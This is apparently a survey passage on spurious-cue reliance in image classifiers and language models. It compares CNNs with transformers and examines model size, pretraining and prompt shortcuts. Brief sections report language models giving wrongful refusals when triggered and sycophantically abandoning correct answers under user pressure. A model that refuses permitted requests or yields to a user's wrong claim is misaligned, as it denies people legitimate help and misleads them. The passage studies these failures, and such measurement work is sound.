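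The ConvNeXt Large result shows that a convolutional network can reach the transformer's score. But ConvNeXt Large is much bigger than ViT-B/16, and the two scores come from different teams with different fine-tuning settings, so the comparison doesn't establish that the two designs are equally robust at the same size.

Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned 78 models on Waterbirds, including older CNNs, ConvNeXts and several kinds of transformer, and saw no qualitative difference between the families. They used the same default settings for all of them and acknowledge that these were poor for some of the transformers, so the comparison might have missed a transformer advantage.

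They also warn against relying on Waterbirds to judge models with large-scale pretraining, because many of the Waterbirds species are classes in the full ImageNet collection. A model pretrained on that collection may have learned to recognise the birds before it saw any Waterbirds images. Both ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt Large had this advantage.

### Five models with ImageNet-1k weights

Le and colleagues fine-tuned three CNNs and two transformers, all pretrained on the same data (ImageNet-1k), on Waterbirds and on skin-lesion photographs from ISIC. One of the CNNs, ResNeXt, is a variant of ResNet that splits its convolutions into parallel groups. Each score is the average of five runs.

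| Model | Type | Waterbirds: average | Waterbirds: worst group | ISIC: average | ISIC: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CNN | 83% | 46% | 84% | 37% |
| ResNet-50 | CNN | 88% | 63% | 83% | 22% |
| ResNeXt | CNN | 89% | 70% | 86% | 42% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 87% | 65% | 83% | 16% |
| DeiT | Transformer | 88% | 66% | 83% | 12% |

On Waterbirds, both transformers score between ResNet-50 and ResNeXt. The three CNNs' scores differ by up to 24 points, so knowing that a model is a CNN doesn't help much in predicting its score.

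On ISIC, the worst group is malignant lesions with a coloured patch. Le and colleagues created this group by inserting patches into 821 test images. Both transformers did worse than every CNN, but the gap depended heavily on the CNN. ViT-B/16 was 26 points behind ResNeXt and 6 points behind ResNet-50.

The ISIC scores also combine two kinds of error: missing malignant lesions in general and missing them because of a patch. ResNet-18 recognised 57% of malignant lesions without a patch and 37% with one, so the patch accounts for 20 points of its 63% error on lesions with a patch. A model that rarely predicts "malignant" would score badly on malignant lesions with a patch however little it relied on patches. The similar average accuracies don't rule this out for the transformers, because 78% of the test images are benign. Comparing each model's detection rate with and without the patch would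 be a better test of its reliance.

### What each comparison controls

Pretraining both architectures on the same data removes the most obvious confound but leaves several others, including the training recipe. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, a modern recipe more than doubled the accuracy that a ResNet-50 retained on images without local shape.

The choice of starting weights can also affect how much a model relies on backgrounds. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2024), in *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly*, used Spawrious, a set of generated dog images in which the background predicts the breed in training but not in testing. A ResNet-50 reached 87.4% on the test images when it started from one published set of weights and 71.4% with another. This 16-point difference within one architecture is nearly twice ViT-B/16's lead over the largest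 CNN in the 2022 study.

Differences in fine-tuning also confound the comparison. Ghosal and colleagues used an initial learning rate of 0.03 for the transformers and 0.003 for the CNNs. They trained ViT-B/16 for 2,000 steps and the CNNs for 500, or about 214 and 53 passes through the Waterbirds training set. In a separate experiment with the Small transformer, accuracy on the rare groups kept improving for about 50 passes, well after average accuracy had levelled off. The CNNs barely got that many passes, at a tenth of the learning rate, so they might have benefited from more training. However, they had already fitted every training image, including the exceptions.

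The fine-tuning settings in the 2022 study may have hurt DeiT more than the CNNs. The three sizes of DeiT scored between 41.8% and 46.7% in that study, but Le and colleagues got 66% from a DeiT that also had ImageNet-1k weights, using a learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 32 images instead of 512. This difference of at least 19 points is larger than the 15.7 points by which DeiT-B trailed the largest CNN, so the reversal with ImageNet-1k weights could be partly a result of how Ghosal and colleagues fine-tuned the transformers.

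One way to deal with this is to tune each model separately. Marinho (2026), in *Object-independent evaluation of small-data astronomical image classifiers*, did so with telescope images of 370 objects: galaxies, nebulae and two kinds of star cluster. ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 both started from ImageNet-1k weights, and Marinho tried 12 configurations of each on validation data. On 73 new objects, the average accuracy across the four classes was 87.4% for ResNet-50 and 86.6% for ViT-B/16. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 4.8 points in the transformer's favour to 6.2 in the CNN's.

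The two networks could rely on shortcuts to different degrees despite their equal accuracy, because the test images contain the same shortcuts as the training images. Simple classifiers that used no pixels, only properties such as the width of the field of view and the object's catalogued size, reached 72% to 74%. Marinho also trained both networks on images with the centre blacked out. ResNet-50 then scored 73.7% and ViT-B/16 80.0%, so both could get a lot of information from the surroundings.

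*Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) has the most closely matched training recipes of these comparisons, and its transformer still did better than its convolutional network on unusual images. *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that the study's two networks, DeiT-S and ResNet-50, were also similar in size, and that the transformer's apparent advantage against adversarial changes disappeared.

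The table shows which factors each study matched between CNNs and transformers.

| Study | Pretraining data | Pretraining recipe | Parameter count | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosal and colleagues | Matched | Not matched | One close pair | Different settings for each family |
| Izmailov and colleagues, 78 models | Varied | Varied | Varied | Same settings, poor for some transformers |
| Le and colleagues | Matched | Not matched | Not matched | Same settings, not tuned |
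| Marinho, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 | Matched | Not matched | Not matched | Tuned separately |
| *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* | Matched | Matched | Matched | Not applicable |

Only the last study matches both the recipe and the size, but it didn't train the networks on data with a known spurious cue. So none of the five isolates how architecture affects reliance on such a cue.

### Hybrids and state-space models

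Some newer networks don't belong to either family. MaxViT, for example, combines convolution with attention. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* reports its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds alongside those of five transformers, before any correction:

| Model | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| CLIP | 50.7% |
| DeiT | 73.3% |
| MaxViT (hybrid) | 77.7% |
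| DINO | 80.0% |
| Swin | 83.4% |
| DINOv2 | 96.7% |

The hybrid is in the middle of the range. The transformers' scores alone span 46 points, and much of this spread may come from pretraining, since CLIP learned from captions while DINO and DINOv2 learned from images without labels. A CNN with CLIP pretraining does about as badly as the CLIP transformer. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports 47.2% for a CLIP model built on ConvNeXt and not trained on Waterbirds. These scores come from different set-ups, so small differences between them mean little.

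Marinho also tested a custom hybrid of a CNN and a transformer, which reached 77.3% on the telescope images, about 10 points below the two standard networks. The hybrid had no pretraining, so we can't infer much about hybrid designs from this result.

State-space models such as VMamba process the patches of an image in sequence and carry information forward in a running memory. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (2024) compares them with ConvNeXt, Swin and ViT, and its tests include two sets of ImageNet pictures with altered backgrounds. Such tests measure how well a model classifies objects against unfamiliar backgrounds, but not how strongly it would learn to rely on a background that predicts the label in fine-tuning, which Waterbirds does measure.

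### How much of the architecture effect remains for each cue

The two families don't differ consistently in how much they rely on backgrounds. Which family does better on Waterbirds depends on the pretrained weights, the fine-tuning and the particular CNN. When *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) applied the same background correction to a ResNet-50 and a ViT, the ViT had slightly higher average accuracy but slightly lower worst-group accuracy.

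A model's general accuracy may be a better guide. In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Li (2026) sampled 40 ImageNet classifiers, including CNNs, transformers and hybrids. Li pasted eight kinds of animal and vehicle onto eight kinds of background and used half of the classifiers to find the hardest pairing, which put aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. On new photographs, 14 of the other classifiers averaged 50.3% accuracy with random pairings and 43.7% with the hardest one.

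All 14 classifiers lost accuracy, and those with lower ImageNet accuracy generally lost more (the rank correlation was −0.80). A CNN and a transformer could therefore differ in their sensitivity to backgrounds only because they differ in ImageNet accuracy. Classifiers with additional training data also tended to lose less, so accuracy isn't the only factor.

CNNs may have an advantage for only one kind of cue, small artefacts. The ISIC result supports this, as does Suhail and Sethi's white-square experiment, in which the CNN lost less accuracy than the transformer. However, ResNet-50 still scored low on ISIC, so choosing a CNN does not protect against such cues.

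When gender is the shortcut in CelebA, the differences between CNNs and vision transformers are small and depend on the task. Ghosal and colleagues used grey hair as the label, and about 80% of the people with grey hair in the training data were men. With ImageNet-21k weights, worst-group accuracy was 94.1% for ViT-B/16 and 89.8% for the largest CNN. With ImageNet-1k weights, it was 88.0% for DeiT-B, 88.3% for the largest CNN and 90.9% for the smallest CNN. When Izmailov and colleagues used blond hair as the label, the best worst-group accuracy after standard training was only 51%, from an older CNN, a ResNet-101 with ImageNet-1k weights.

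The evidence on colour is mixed. Ghosal and colleagues fine-tuned models to tell the digits 0 and 1 apart on backgrounds whose colour predicted the digit. They then tested how well a confidence score separated familiar images from images of other digits on some of the same backgrounds. The AUC was 0.99 for ViT-B/16 and between 0.81 and 0.88 for the three CNNs. This suggests an advantage for the transformer, but confidence on unfamiliar digits is only indirect evidence of which cue the model uses to classify 0 and 1.

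CNNs and transformers show no clear difference in how much accuracy they lose when colour is removed from ordinary photographs. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, the transformers retained 94% to 98% of their accuracy on greyscale images and the CNNs retained 86% to 99%. EfficientNet, a CNN, retained the most, and MobileNetV3, a much smaller CNN, retained the least.

Among the cues studied, texture has the best evidence of a difference between convolutional networks and vision transformers when training is matched. In the 2021 study that matched training recipes, DeiT-S still outperformed ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet, whose images have misleading textures. Based on its experiments, the study attributed DeiT-S's lead on unusual images to self-attention. However, Hermann and colleagues found almost no change in shape bias when they replaced convolution with local attention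 in a ResNet-50.

Vision transformers' advantage over ResNet-50 doesn't extend to every CNN. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* tested the smallest versions of ConvNeXt, a CNN, and Swin, a transformer, on ImageNet-S, a set of sketches, which lack most of the texture and colour of photographs. ConvNeXt scored 34.0% and Swin 29.2%, although their accuracies on ImageNet photographs differed by only 1 point. Other design choices that ConvNeXt shares with transformers may therefore affect reliance on texture more than the choice between convolution and attention does.

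## How model size affects reliance on spurious cues

Many of the CNNs and transformers compared above also differ in size, and studies that vary size alone seem to contradict each other. One found that larger models made more errors on the rare groups, but another, a year later, found that increasing size never raised these errors and sometimes reduced them. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in the training objective, the use of pretraining, and the size of the smallest model.

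Several results below are worst-group errors. The worst-group error is 100% minus the worst-group accuracy, so lower is better.

### Larger models with upweighted groups

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, studied overparameterised models, which have more than enough weights to fit every training example. They didn't use the standard loss for their main experiments. They upweighted the small groups so that every group had the same total influence:

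$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\hat p_{g_i}}\,\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big),$$

where $\hat p_{g_i}$ is the share of training images in the same group as image $i$. On Waterbirds, a waterbird on land gets a weight of about 86 and a landbird on land gets 1.4.

For CelebA, they trained a 10-layer ResNet and increased its width from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they computed up to 10,000 random features from the representation of a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18. Each feature is a ReLU applied to a weighted sum with random, fixed weights. Only the final linear classifier was trainable, so the number of random features set the model's size. The table gives worst-group errors for this training and for standard training.

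| Dataset | Training | Best small model | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | About 44% | About 44% |
| Waterbirds | Small groups upweighted | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
| CelebA | Standard | Over 50% | Over 50% |
| CelebA | Small groups upweighted | 25.6% | Over 60% |

On Waterbirds, the large models with upweighting did about as badly as models with standard training. Greater size therefore cancelled the benefit of upweighting. Average error fell with size in the same experiments, so someone who looked only at the average would have chosen a large model.

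The best small models could not fit all their training data. The one for Waterbirds, which had 90 random features, misclassified 17.7% of the training images in its worst group. The large models classified every training image correctly but did much worse than the small ones on new images from the rare groups.

### Why a large model can afford to use the cue

Sagawa and colleagues explain the result by how much a model has to memorise:

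1. A large model can fit a single training example through details that no other example shares. This hardly changes its output for anything else.
2. Many different sets of weights therefore fit the training data perfectly. In linear models, training with the usual classification loss leads to the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights that classifies every example by a given margin.
3. Memorising an example takes extra weight, so this preference favours solutions that memorise few examples.
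4. A model that uses the cue has to memorise only the exceptions. A model that uses the core feature has to memorise every example in which that feature is unclear, and those occur in all the groups.
5. The memorised details don't recur in new images, so a model that uses the cue gets new exceptions wrong.

Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 examples labeled +1 or −1, and that the spurious cue and the core feature also take these values. The cue matches the label in 950 examples and the core feature in 800. The core feature is equally likely to match the label whether or not the cue does. Each example also has its own noise pattern, at right angles to all the others and with a squared length of 100. For every example, the model's output must have the same sign as the label and a magnitude of at least 1.

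With a weight of 1 on the cue, 950 examples meet this requirement, and the other 50 have an output of 1 in the wrong direction. Correcting each exception means using its noise pattern to shift its output by 2 in the right direction, which adds $2^2/100=0.04$ to the sum of squared weights. The total is $1+50\times0.04=3$. With a weight of 1 on the core feature instead, 200 examples need correcting, and the total is $1+200\times0.04=9$.

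Using the cue carries a smaller penalty than using the core feature. The best mixture of the two has a slightly smaller penalty, 2.3, but it gives the cue almost four times as much weight as the core feature, so the cue determines the prediction on every new example. Accuracy on new exceptions is 0%, whereas a model that used the core feature would get 80% of them right.

A small model without access to the noise patterns can't memorise anything, so it has to choose the feature that produces the lower training error. The preferred feature then depends on the objective:

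| Model and training | Measure | Cue | Core feature | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, standard | Training error | 5% | 20% | Cue |
| Small, exceptions upweighted to half the total | Weighted training error | 50% | 20% | Core feature |
| Large, standard or upweighted | Sum of squared weights | 3 | 9 | Cue |
| Large, 50 exceptions and 50 other examples | Sum of squared weights | 3 | 1.8 | Core feature |

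Upweighting makes no difference to the large model because the model already classifies every training example correctly, so there are no errors to penalize more heavily. For linear models that can fit all the data, the weighted and unweighted objectives lead to the same classifier.

The last row of the table shows results for subsampling, which discards examples until all groups are the same size. When Sagawa and colleagues subsampled the data, larger models had lower worst-group error on both datasets, as expected from the memorisation argument. On CelebA, a large model trained on 3.4% of the images had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small model with upweighting. Their average errors were almost the same.

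Simulations also support the argument. On 3,000 artificial examples, 10% of which were exceptions, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the largest models levelled off at about 55%. Larger models did better than small ones when the researchers replaced the cue with noise or made the groups equal in size. Increasing model size raised worst-group error only when the cue was at least as informative as the core feature.

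The formal proof covers a much more extreme case than Waterbirds. It shows that a large enough linear model has a worst-group error of at least 2/3 when at most one training example in 2,001 is an exception. In Waterbirds, 5% of training examples are exceptions, about 100 times that share. The explanation assumes that models rely on the cue because it is less noisy than the core feature. The proof doesn't cover cases where the core feature is reliable but complex, as in the experiments on simplicity bias.

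### Larger models with standard training

Most projects have no group labels, so they can't upweight groups. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) therefore tested the effect of size under standard training in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*. They varied the depth and width of several networks, including ResNets, VGGs (an older family of CNNs) and BERT, and trained each until it fitted nearly all its training data.

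The experiments used Waterbirds, two CelebA tasks and MultiNLI. In MultiNLI, a model classifies whether one sentence implies another ("entailment"), contradicts it or does neither. The spurious cue is negation, because words such as "never" appear far more often in contradictions. Only 1,483 of the 205,357 training pairs contain a negation word and are labelled "entailment".

| Starting weights | Waterbirds | CelebA, two tasks | MultiNLI |
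|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Larger models better | No clear effect | Larger models better |
| Random | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Size never raised worst-group error. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet-152 had about 18% less of it than a pretrained ResNet-18.

The difference in training objective explains much of the apparent conflict with the 2020 study. Pham and colleagues repeated that study's random-feature experiment on Waterbirds with standard training. Worst-group error fell as they added features, then stayed at around 50% beyond 1,000 features. Small models had an advantage over larger ones with upweighting, but not with standard training.

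The two studies also covered different ranges of model size. The best models in the 2020 study were too small to fit their training data, whereas even the smallest ResNet in the 2021 study has millions of weights and can memorise the 240 exceptions in Waterbirds. The 2021 study therefore can't show what happens when a model first becomes able to memorise, because all its models already could.

Pretraining accounts for the cases in which size helped. Larger networks may benefit more from pretraining and start with better features for recognising birds or comparing sentences. This would explain why the same designs didn't improve with size when trained from random weights. It doesn't explain why pretrained models also didn't improve with size on CelebA, unless pretraining on ImageNet produces few useful features for recognising hair colour or lipstick.

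Error rates can also be high even when they change little with model size. Pham and colleagues compared their results for standard training on Waterbirds with published results for group DRO, a method that minimises loss on the worst-performing group and needs group labels. Worst-group accuracy was 39.5% with standard training and 84.6% with group DRO, a much larger difference than any change in model size produced.

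The finding that size doesn't hurt may not apply to models used without fine-tuning. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared such models that differed only in size and found that the larger ones had lower worst-group accuracy on average. Greater depth also increased shortcut bias in the toy networks of Hermann and colleagues, but not in the ResNets and VGGs.

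### Overparameterisation as a hidden penalty on weights

The memorisation argument assumes that the core feature is noisy, which makes the cue useful for prediction. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) shows that a model can learn a cue even when it adds no information about the label.

In their setting, an input has a core part $x$ and a spurious part $y$, each with $d$ numbers. The label $g$ is a weighted sum of the core part plus random noise. To measure reliance on the cue, they replace the core part with an unrelated one, $\tilde x$, and check whether the model's output still varies with the original label:

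$$C=\operatorname{Cov}\big(f(\tilde x,\,y),\,g\big).$$

For example, researchers might put a truck on the blue background from a picture of a boat. If the output still leans towards "boat", the model is using the background, and $C$ is positive.

They first study ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of squared weights. Without the penalty, and with more examples than inputs, $C$ is zero on average. The penalty changes this because spreading weight over two correlated features gives a smaller sum of squares than putting it all on one. The table shows the weights for one core feature and one cue with a correlation of 0.8, when data are unlimited and the correct weights are 1 and 0.

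| Penalty $\lambda$ | Weight on the core feature | Weight on the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

As the penalty grows, the weight on the cue rises and then falls. It falls because the penalty shrinks the whole output, which isn't a real improvement, since the cue has almost as much influence as the core feature. Bombari and Mondelli also prove that, with enough data, the penalty with the best ordinary test accuracy is in the range where reliance on the cue is still increasing. Tuning the penalty for ordinary accuracy will therefore produce a model that uses the cue to some extent.

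The simplicity of the cue also matters. In this theory, a cue is simple if most of its variation lies along a few directions, as when all the pixels of a blue background change together. The upper limit on $C$ rises with the variance along the strongest direction. When the researchers evened out the variation in the backgrounds of boat and truck photographs, reliance on the backgrounds fell.

The link to model size comes from a random-feature model with $p$ features, where $p$ is much larger than the number of training examples $n$. Bombari and Mondelli prove that this model gives nearly the same outputs as ridge regression on the original inputs with a penalty of

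$$\tilde\lambda=\frac{2d\,\tilde\mu^2}{n\,\mu_1^2}+\frac{2d}{p\,\mu_1^2}\,\lambda,$$

where $\mu_1$ measures the linear part of the activation function and $\tilde\mu$ the nonlinear part. Even if the developer sets $\lambda$ to zero, the first term remains, so the model behaves as if it had a penalty and learns the cue. In one experiment with no explicit penalty, the hidden penalty was about 0.05 for tanh units, and the model relied on the cue. For units that were almost linear, it was about 0.005, and reliance was close to zero.

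The first term doesn't contain $p$, so once a network is far larger than its training set, making it even larger shouldn't increase its reliance on the cue. This fits the flat trends that Pham and colleagues found in networks trained from random weights. However, the theory describes regression with a fixed random first layer, so it leaves out feature learning.

A penalty on weights increases reliance on a cue, but Sagawa and colleagues found that a strong penalty reduced worst-group error in large models when combined with upweighting. The penalty stopped the models from fitting every exception, so the upweighted errors could influence the result again. With standard training, the same penalty left worst-group error as high as before or raised it.

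### Shortcuts in prompts

A language model can pick up a cue without any change to its weights. During in-context learning, the model infers a task from a few solved examples in the prompt, and any accidental pattern in those examples can serve as a shortcut.

In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of model size with two GPT-2 models and four OPT models of 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. Each prompt contained four solved examples, mostly reviews labelled as positive or negative. The researchers added a trigger, either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut.", to the examples with one label, then added the same trigger to test reviews with the other label. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the OPT models lost.

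| Model | Film reviews (SST2), word | Film reviews (SST2), sentence | Product reviews, sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 5.8 | 21.8 | 49.8 |
| OPT-2.7B | 0.8 | 27.4 | 58.6 |
| OPT-6.7B | 8.5 | 23.6 | 49.2 |
| OPT-13B | 20.6 | 33.7 | 34.6 |

Tang and colleagues concluded that larger models exploit shortcuts more. They tested two triggers on each of four datasets, and the largest OPT model lost the most accuracy in six of the eight tests. The three smaller models showed no steady trend with size, and on product reviews with the sentence trigger, the largest model lost the least.

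The GPT-2 comparison is weaker evidence. With the word trigger, the larger GPT-2 lost an average of 34 points and the smaller one lost 1, but the smaller one was close to chance from the start. It had little accuracy to lose, so its small drop is not evidence of robustness.

A year later, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested LLaMA2-Chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. One test used sentence pairs in which the second sentence contained only words from the first but did not follow from it. For example, "The actor was encouraged by the lawyer" does not imply "The actor encouraged the lawyer". A model that treats shared words as a sign of implication gets these pairs wrong. The table shows each model's accuracy on them.

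| Prompt | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 40.0% | 42.2% | 40.7% |
| With three solved examples | 75.3% | 48.5% | 3.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 46.0% | 74.6% | 69.7% |
| Solved examples and step-by-step reasoning | 34.9% | 51.1% | 66.2% |

As the models grew, accuracy fell sharply when the prompt contained only solved examples, but rose when the prompt also asked for reasoning.

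The model that scored 3.6% also scored 100% on pairs with shared words where the first sentence did imply the second, so it was answering "entailment" for almost every pair with shared words. It scored 57.8% on an ordinary set with three equally common labels, where a constant answer would score 33%, so it did not give the same answer to all inputs. The shared words, or something else about the pairs that had them, must have triggered the "entailment" answer.

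In their review of this research, *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), Song, Li and colleagues found several studies in which larger models were more prone to shortcuts. They suggest that larger models are better at learning new rules from the examples in a prompt, so they also learn more from misleading ones. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) offers a related theoretical explanation, in which small models concentrate on the most important hidden features, while large ones cover more features and are easier to distract.

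These results are now mainly of historical interest, since the models are far weaker than current ones. Even in 2024, GPT-4 got at least 99% of the shared-word pairs right with every type of prompt. It did worse on some other shortcuts, so it may still have relied on them.

### Cues learned in fine-tuning

Comparing models fine-tuned on the same data is a fairer test of size. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2 models of 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters this way. They built 21,606 training examples in which sentence structure predicted the subject area. For instance, facts about places always came in one grammatical pattern and facts about people in another. They then tested the models on the same facts, using the pattern from a different subject area.

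| Model (instruction-tuned) | Accuracy, usual pattern | Accuracy, pattern from another area | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 93% | 42% | 51 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 92% | 51% | 41 |
| OLMo-2 13B | 94% | 40% | 54 |

The largest model relied on the spurious cue about as much as the smallest. Size did help with paraphrased questions, where accuracy within the usual subject area rose from 53% to 84%. A larger model can therefore handle new wording better without relying less on the cue. The study's correlation was perfect and artificial, so the accuracy drops may be larger than in real use.

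In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied accidental correlations in the data used for post-training, the stage that turns a language model into an assistant. Developers often assemble this data from many collections. Each can have its own patterns of wording or format, which the model may treat as signals.

They used Tülu 3, an open model with published training data. It comes in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters that share the same supervised fine-tuning data. To measure how strongly a model had learned a correlation, they took ordinary prompts, added the suspected trigger and recorded how much more often the associated behaviour occurred. They compared the three versions on three correlations:

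- Questions in Malay or Indonesian led to unusually short answers.
- The phrase "Write a Python function" led to code without an introduction.
- A mathematics problem with a character's backstory led to a particular solution format.

All three versions had learned the correlations to a significant extent. The 8B model showed them most consistently, but there was no clear trend with size. Murray and colleagues used the 8B model as their main testbed, which may have favoured correlations that are strong in that model. Three correlations are too few to estimate a general effect of size, but they show that a model 50 times as large as another can learn the same accidental patterns from the same data.

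Commercial models from late 2025 behave similarly. When Murray and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 "Is 5+8=13?", it said this was incorrect, then gave 13 as the correct answer. Their automated search found behaviour triggered in the wrong setting in every model tested, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5.

Within the Claude 4.5 family, the search produced wrongful refusals in 100% of its final prompts for Haiku, the smallest tier, and 1% for Opus, the largest. It produced unnecessary code in 28% for Haiku and 32% for Opus. Because the search looks for failures, these rates don't show how often users would encounter these failures. The models' training data may also differ, so size isn't the only possible cause of the differences.

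### Other cues in the context

The effect of size appears to depend on the kind of cue. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how much a passage in the prompt changes the probability of different answers, using 20 models from four families. Larger models were less likely to repeat the passage, but it had more influence on the probability of answers that neither appeared in it nor fitted the question. A test that measures only copying would therefore make larger models seem more robust than they are.

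A user's opinion can also act as a cue. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), every model was most accurate when the user stated the correct answer and least accurate when the user stated a wrong one. Larger models kept their correct answers more reliably under pressure, but when they did give one up, they tended to be more confident in the wrong answer.

*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) reports that the larger model scored higher in 74.8% of pairwise comparisons between vision-language models. Smaller models did better on a minority of tasks, such as spatial reasoning across several images. Step-by-step reasoning removed many of these reversals, but about a quarter of the 375 persisted. The tests measure accuracy, so spurious cues are only one possible reason for the reversals.

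### Checking which case applies to a particular model

The most useful check for a classifier is to compare its accuracy on the rarest group in the training data with its accuracy on that group in new data. Much higher training accuracy, as with the ResNet-50 in the original Waterbirds study, suggests that the model has memorised the rare training examples. Upweighting them is then unlikely to help on its own, and a smaller model will help only if it is too small to memorise them or is trained with a penalty that prevents memorisation.

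Upweighting the rare group can influence which feature a model uses if the model still makes errors on that group in training. Switching to a larger model could undo that benefit even if average accuracy improves, so it is worth measuring worst-group accuracy again after the switch.

With standard training, a larger pretrained model is worth trying if pretraining is likely to have taught it the core feature, as ImageNet does for birds. A fair comparison requires fine-tuning two sizes from the same family on the same data, more than once each, because results can vary as much between runs as between sizes. If both models start from random weights, the larger one will probably do no better on the worst group.

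How to test a language model for reliance on a spurious cue depends on where the cue comes from. If the cue may be in the prompt, a tester can attach it to the wrong label and compare accuracy with and without it, both for direct answers and for step-by-step reasoning. The tester should report accuracy separately for each label, so that a model that always gives the same answer doesn't look robust on half of the test.

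If fine-tuning may have introduced the cue, the tester can add the suspected trigger to ordinary prompts, as Murray and colleagues did, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If a small model fails this test, a larger model fine-tuned on the same data should be tested too before anyone relies on it.

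## How pretraining affects reliance on spurious cues

Pretraining can reduce reliance on a spurious cue by making the core feature easy to extract before the model sees any task data. It can also introduce other spurious cues, because the model learns correlations from its pretraining data that may not be apparent in the task data.

Pretraining on one dataset can make a model rely less on one spurious cue and more on another. On Waterbirds, a Base-size vision transformer had a worst-group accuracy 45 points higher with ImageNet-21k weights than with ImageNet-1k weights. However, *Invisible Shortcuts* found that JPEG compression and other image processing distracted models more when they were pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

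### Learning from a few counterexamples

A counterexample is a training example in which the cue doesn't match the label, such as a waterbird on land. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) examined why pretrained text models such as BERT handle spurious cues better than models trained from scratch. Their two tasks were deciding whether one sentence implies another and deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing.

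"An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models" (Tu et al., 2020) found that pretrained models generalised better from the few counterexamples in the training data. When counterexamples were very scarce, pretrained models did as badly as those trained from scratch. This makes sense, because pretraining can make the core feature available to a model but gives it no information about which of two equally predictive features the developer wants.

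For cases with very few counterexamples, Tu and colleagues trained the model on related tasks at the same time. The right tasks improved accuracy on the difficult examples without lowering it on ordinary ones, mainly because the model learned more from the counterexamples it had. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) reports that RoBERTa, another pretrained text model, acquires a preference for linguistic generalisations, but only eventually.

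Large language models can still pick up spurious cues after pretraining. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) compares Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. In one test, the models were trained on instructions with small constraints using direct preference optimisation, which learns from preferences between answers. When the spurious ratio in the training data rose from 10% to 90%, accuracy fell from 42.4% to 38.2% for the largest model and from 37.4% to 35.8% for the smallest.

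The training method made a larger difference. At the 90% ratio, the three models averaged 32.9% with supervised fine-tuning, 37.1% with DPO and 39.9% with KTO, another method that learns from feedback on answers.

### A comparison of 194 vision-language models

Many people use vision-language models without any task training, which is called zero-shot classification. An image encoder $\phi_I$ turns the image $x$ into a vector, and a text encoder $\phi_T$ does the same for a caption $t_c$ for each class $c$, such as "a photo of a sedan car". The prediction is the class whose caption is most similar to the image:

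$$f(x)=\arg\max_c\;\operatorname{sim}\big(\phi_I(x),\,\phi_T(t_c)\big).$$

With no task data to correct the model, any cue it learned in pretraining can affect the prediction directly. In July 2026, Sarridis and colleagues tested 194 public models in this way. The models belong to 16 families, have 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters, and learned from 24 datasets with 13 million to 12.8 billion examples. The study used three benchmarks:

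- ImageNet accuracy measures general recognition.
- Worst-group accuracy on CelebA, with blond hair as the label, involves one cue, gender.
- Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars involves two cues at once. The task is to tell city cars from country cars in composite images, where the background and an extra object, such as a traffic light or a cow, can each suggest the wrong answer.

The researchers ranked the models by each design property and each score, then computed the Spearman correlation between the rankings. This correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

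| Property | ImageNet | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Number of image patches | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Patch size | −0.60 | −0.38 | −0.22 |
| Image resolution | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.19 |

The amount of data predicts the UrbanCars score moderately well, but model size barely predicts it. ImageNet accuracy also predicts it poorly, with a correlation of 0.27. For example, three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% scored 86.4%, 73.6% and 31.2% on UrbanCars.

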